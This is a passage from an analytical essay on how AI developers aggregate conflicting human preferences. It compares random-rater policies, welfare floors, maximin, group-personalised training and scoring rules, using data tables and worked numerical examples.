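Each person's average welfare is therefore the same with the model as it would be if the developer answered every question by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. The two procedures can still give different answers to a particular question.

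The model matches a randomly drawn rater only if the training questions resemble the ones users will ask and the deployed model picks each response with its fitted probability. Both conditions hold in the ten-person case with β = 1, where the model gave A 80 per cent of the time, as a randomly drawn rater would. With β = 3 it gave A more than 98 per cent of the time, so it no longer matched. The draw also favours raters who supply more data. A rater with 200 answers is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with 20.

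Following a random rater gives minorities some influence, but it reduces welfare. The study measured this loss on four sets of real choices. It fitted each person's weights and calculated what every rule would do, but did not train a language model. One of the sets, Community Alignment, contains comparisons of AI responses by people in five countries, and the analysis covers 2,387 of them. The table gives the share of the best achievable average welfare that people lose if the developer follows a random rater who never makes mistakes. The second column gives the average gap between the share of people who favour the majority's option and the share who favour the other option.

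| Choices about | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost | People mostly differ in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | Strength of preference |
| AI responses | 60 points | 26.0% | Direction of preference |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | Strength of preference |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | Direction of preference |

The loss is more closely related to the size of the majority's lead than to the kind of disagreement. People choosing who should receive donated food lost more than people comparing AI responses, even though they largely agreed about which features were good. Two people who both want to help poorer and nearer recipients can still disagree about a recipient who is poorer but further away. The food data come from only 19 people, so the loss measured there could easily change with a different group.

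### Welfare floors as extra weights

The same study examines floors, where the developer chooses the policy with the highest average welfare among those that leave nobody below a set minimum. With a floor of zero, no one does worse than they would if the model flipped a coin. Other versions limit each person's loss to a fraction, such as 5 per cent, of the most that any policy could give them.

A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to some people in a utilitarian sum. Everyone starts with weight 1/n. Someone who would otherwise fall below the floor receives an additional weight, η, just large enough to bring them up to it, and everyone else's η is zero. Raising that person's floor by a small amount lowers average welfare by η times that amount. With 2,387 people, an η of 0.01 would make one person count about 25 times as much as someone without extra weight.

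If the model in the basic ten-person case can give A or B with any probability, always giving A leaves each of the two people at level 20 worse off by 3 units than a coin flip would. If the developer allows a loss of at most 1 unit, the model has to give A two-thirds of the time. A weighted sum would permit this policy if each of the two counted 1⅓ times as much as each of the other eight, because their weighted loss would then balance the others' gain.

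The result would be the same if the two people were at level 80. These floors set a minimum standard of service and don't give priority to the worse off. A developer with outside estimates of people's well-being could instead set the floor on that, much like the guaranteed minimum that many participants chose in Frohlich's experiments.

Maximin is an extreme case of a floor. If the developer raises everyone's floor together until no policy can meet a higher one, only the maximin policies are left, and the developer can choose the one with the best average. Each further rise of the same size in the floor lowers the average by at least as much as the previous one.

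On the Community Alignment data, the utilitarian rule, RLHF and the random-rater rule each left some people worse off than a coin flip would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this drop was due to a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. Removing any one of them from the data would have let the policy move back towards the utilitarian optimum, which would have benefited the rest.

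It therefore matters whether those few people really hold such unusual preferences. The study fitted each person's weights to about 57 comparisons on average, and the fitted weights correctly predicted about 75 per cent of choices held back for testing. The researchers also split each person's answers in half and used each half to estimate how each person's participation affects everyone else's welfare. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for the trolley problems. Some floors may therefore protect people from losses that exist only in the estimates, while leaving everyone else worse off.

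### Different answers for different groups

With floors or maximin, developers look for a single policy that everyone can accept. Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) avoid some of the conflict by letting the policy depend on who is asking. If groups don't overlap, the developer can simply train one policy for each. But a user may be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and training a separate policy for every combination of ten such characteristics could require about a thousand policies, each with very little data.

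Their method keeps one mixture of responses for each group and serves each user a blend of the mixtures for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the mixtures of all the rater's groups. It also gives more weight in the blend to groups whose mixtures raters have tended to prefer over the blend itself. The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of users, the developer needs about ten times as many comparisons to give it the same guarantee as a group of 10 per cent.

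In the coffee experiment, this method lowered the worst-off group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. In a companion experiment with simulated people, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.07 under the new method.

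Most of the gain came from dividing the population into groups. When the researchers ran their own method with the whole population as the only group, distortion was 1.35. The improvement also remained when they added noise to the raters' choices. These differences are larger and clearer than any that trials have found between the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules, although the personas probably have more consistent tastes than real users.

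The method compares each group's result with the best result that one mixture could give that group, not with other groups' results. A group of satisfied experts can therefore have the highest distortion and determine the worst case. Like any form of personalisation, the method does not resolve disputes about effects on third parties.

### When the rules diverge

All the rules discussed here agree when one option is best for everybody, so they can differ only when the developer must choose between a higher average and a better outcome for someone at the bottom. The consensus trial offered few such choices. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied a setting with more of them in *Balancing Act*. They asked a language model to write reward functions for a health programme with too few staff to contact everyone, based on requests such as "Prioritize agents with old age and agents with low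 education". Some of the functions greatly favoured one of the two groups and others were more even, so a rule that adds up the two groups' benefits could choose a different function from a rule that counts only the smaller benefit. But the "voters" in their system are the clauses of the request, not people who rated anything.

*Optimal Voting* (October 2026) adjusts the degree of priority between the extremes, in theory and with simulated voters. It considers scoring rules, which give each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. For large populations, the best number of points for a place is the average value of g(u), where u is the well-being that people get from the option they rank there. This result assumes that people's utilities are independent and that no option is expected in advance to be more popular than another.

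With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a first place can score 1 point and a last place 0. A middle place then scores 0.50 under the utilitarian rule (the Borda count), 0.57 under the square-root rule and 0.67 under the Nash rule. If utilities never come close to zero, the score for a middle place approaches 1 as the priority for the worst-off grows towards maximin. In that limit, the rule only counts how many people rank an option last.

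Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, another 30 per cent as Z, Y, X, and the last 10 per cent as Y, Z, X. For every 100 people, X gets 60 points under all three rules, while Y gets 55 under the utilitarian rule, 61 under the square-root rule and 70 under the Nash rule. Even mild priority makes Y the winner, because 40 per cent of people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last.

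In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, no standard scoring rule did well at every degree of priority, with one exception. In a more structured population, where people and options were points in a cube and people preferred the options nearest to them, the Borda count did about as well as the best scoring rule the researchers could find at each degree of priority. For such a population, it would be hard to improve on an ordinary reward model by changing the rule, at least if the reward model could score each response separately and the trained model always gave the response with the highest score.

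The degree of priority also stops mattering if the developer picks options at random, with chances proportional to their points. Under the same assumptions about utilities, the best such rule is to follow a random person's first choice, whether the goal is the utilitarian sum, the Nash rule or maximin. Changing the points would only make the developer more likely to choose something nobody ranks first. This suggests that how a model turns scores into answers can matter more than the function that combines them. A developer who always gives the top-scoring response has more reason to think about γ than one who samples in proportion to people's votes.

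### What each rule costs, and what one bad estimate can do

The trials don't compare smooth priority, maximin and floors on the same trained model, but a simple case shows how the rules differ. Suppose response A puts 99 people at level 60 and one person, Dina, at 30, while response B puts all 100 at 40. The developer may also mix the two responses, and applies each rule to people's expected levels.

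| Rule | Policy | Average level | Dina's level | Average lost if Dina is really at 60 under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of well-being | Always A | 59.7 | 30 | 0 |
| Atkinson, γ = 0.5 or γ = 2 | Always A | 59.7 | 30 | 0 |
| Floor at 35 | A half the time | 49.9 | 35 | 10 |
| Maximin | Always B | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Maximin lowers the average by nearly 20 units to raise Dina by 10. The floor halves both that loss and her gain. Smooth priority doesn't help her, because a gain of 10 for one person outweighs a loss of 20 for each of 99 others only if the priority is extreme. If the developer had to always give A or always give B, an Atkinson rule would rank B higher only if γ exceeded about 17.

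The last column supposes that the developer has underestimated Dina's level under A because she gave a few careless answers. The error makes no difference under the sum or under these two degrees of priority. Under maximin, each member of the population loses 20 units and nobody benefits. The floor again gives a result in between, though it would have caused no loss if the developer had set it at 30.

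Smooth priority isn't always so robust. Atkinson rules with γ of 1 or more give unlimited weight to people near zero, so a bad enough estimate of one person's level can outweigh everyone else. If the developer estimated Dina's level under A at 1 instead of 30, the rule with γ = 2 would rank B above A. This can't happen with the square root, because even an estimate of zero would lower the total of about 775 by only 7.7 points. A developer who wants strong priority could cap the weight that any one person can receive, or use a Kolm–Pollak rule, whose weights stay finite at zero.

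Estimating levels for groups, as in the maximin trial, makes all the rules less sensitive to careless raters. If errors are independent, the average for 30 people is about 5.5 times as precise as the estimate for one. But grouping hides people like Dina. If the other 29 members of her group are all at 60, the group's average under A is 59, and a maximin rule that compares groups would choose A.
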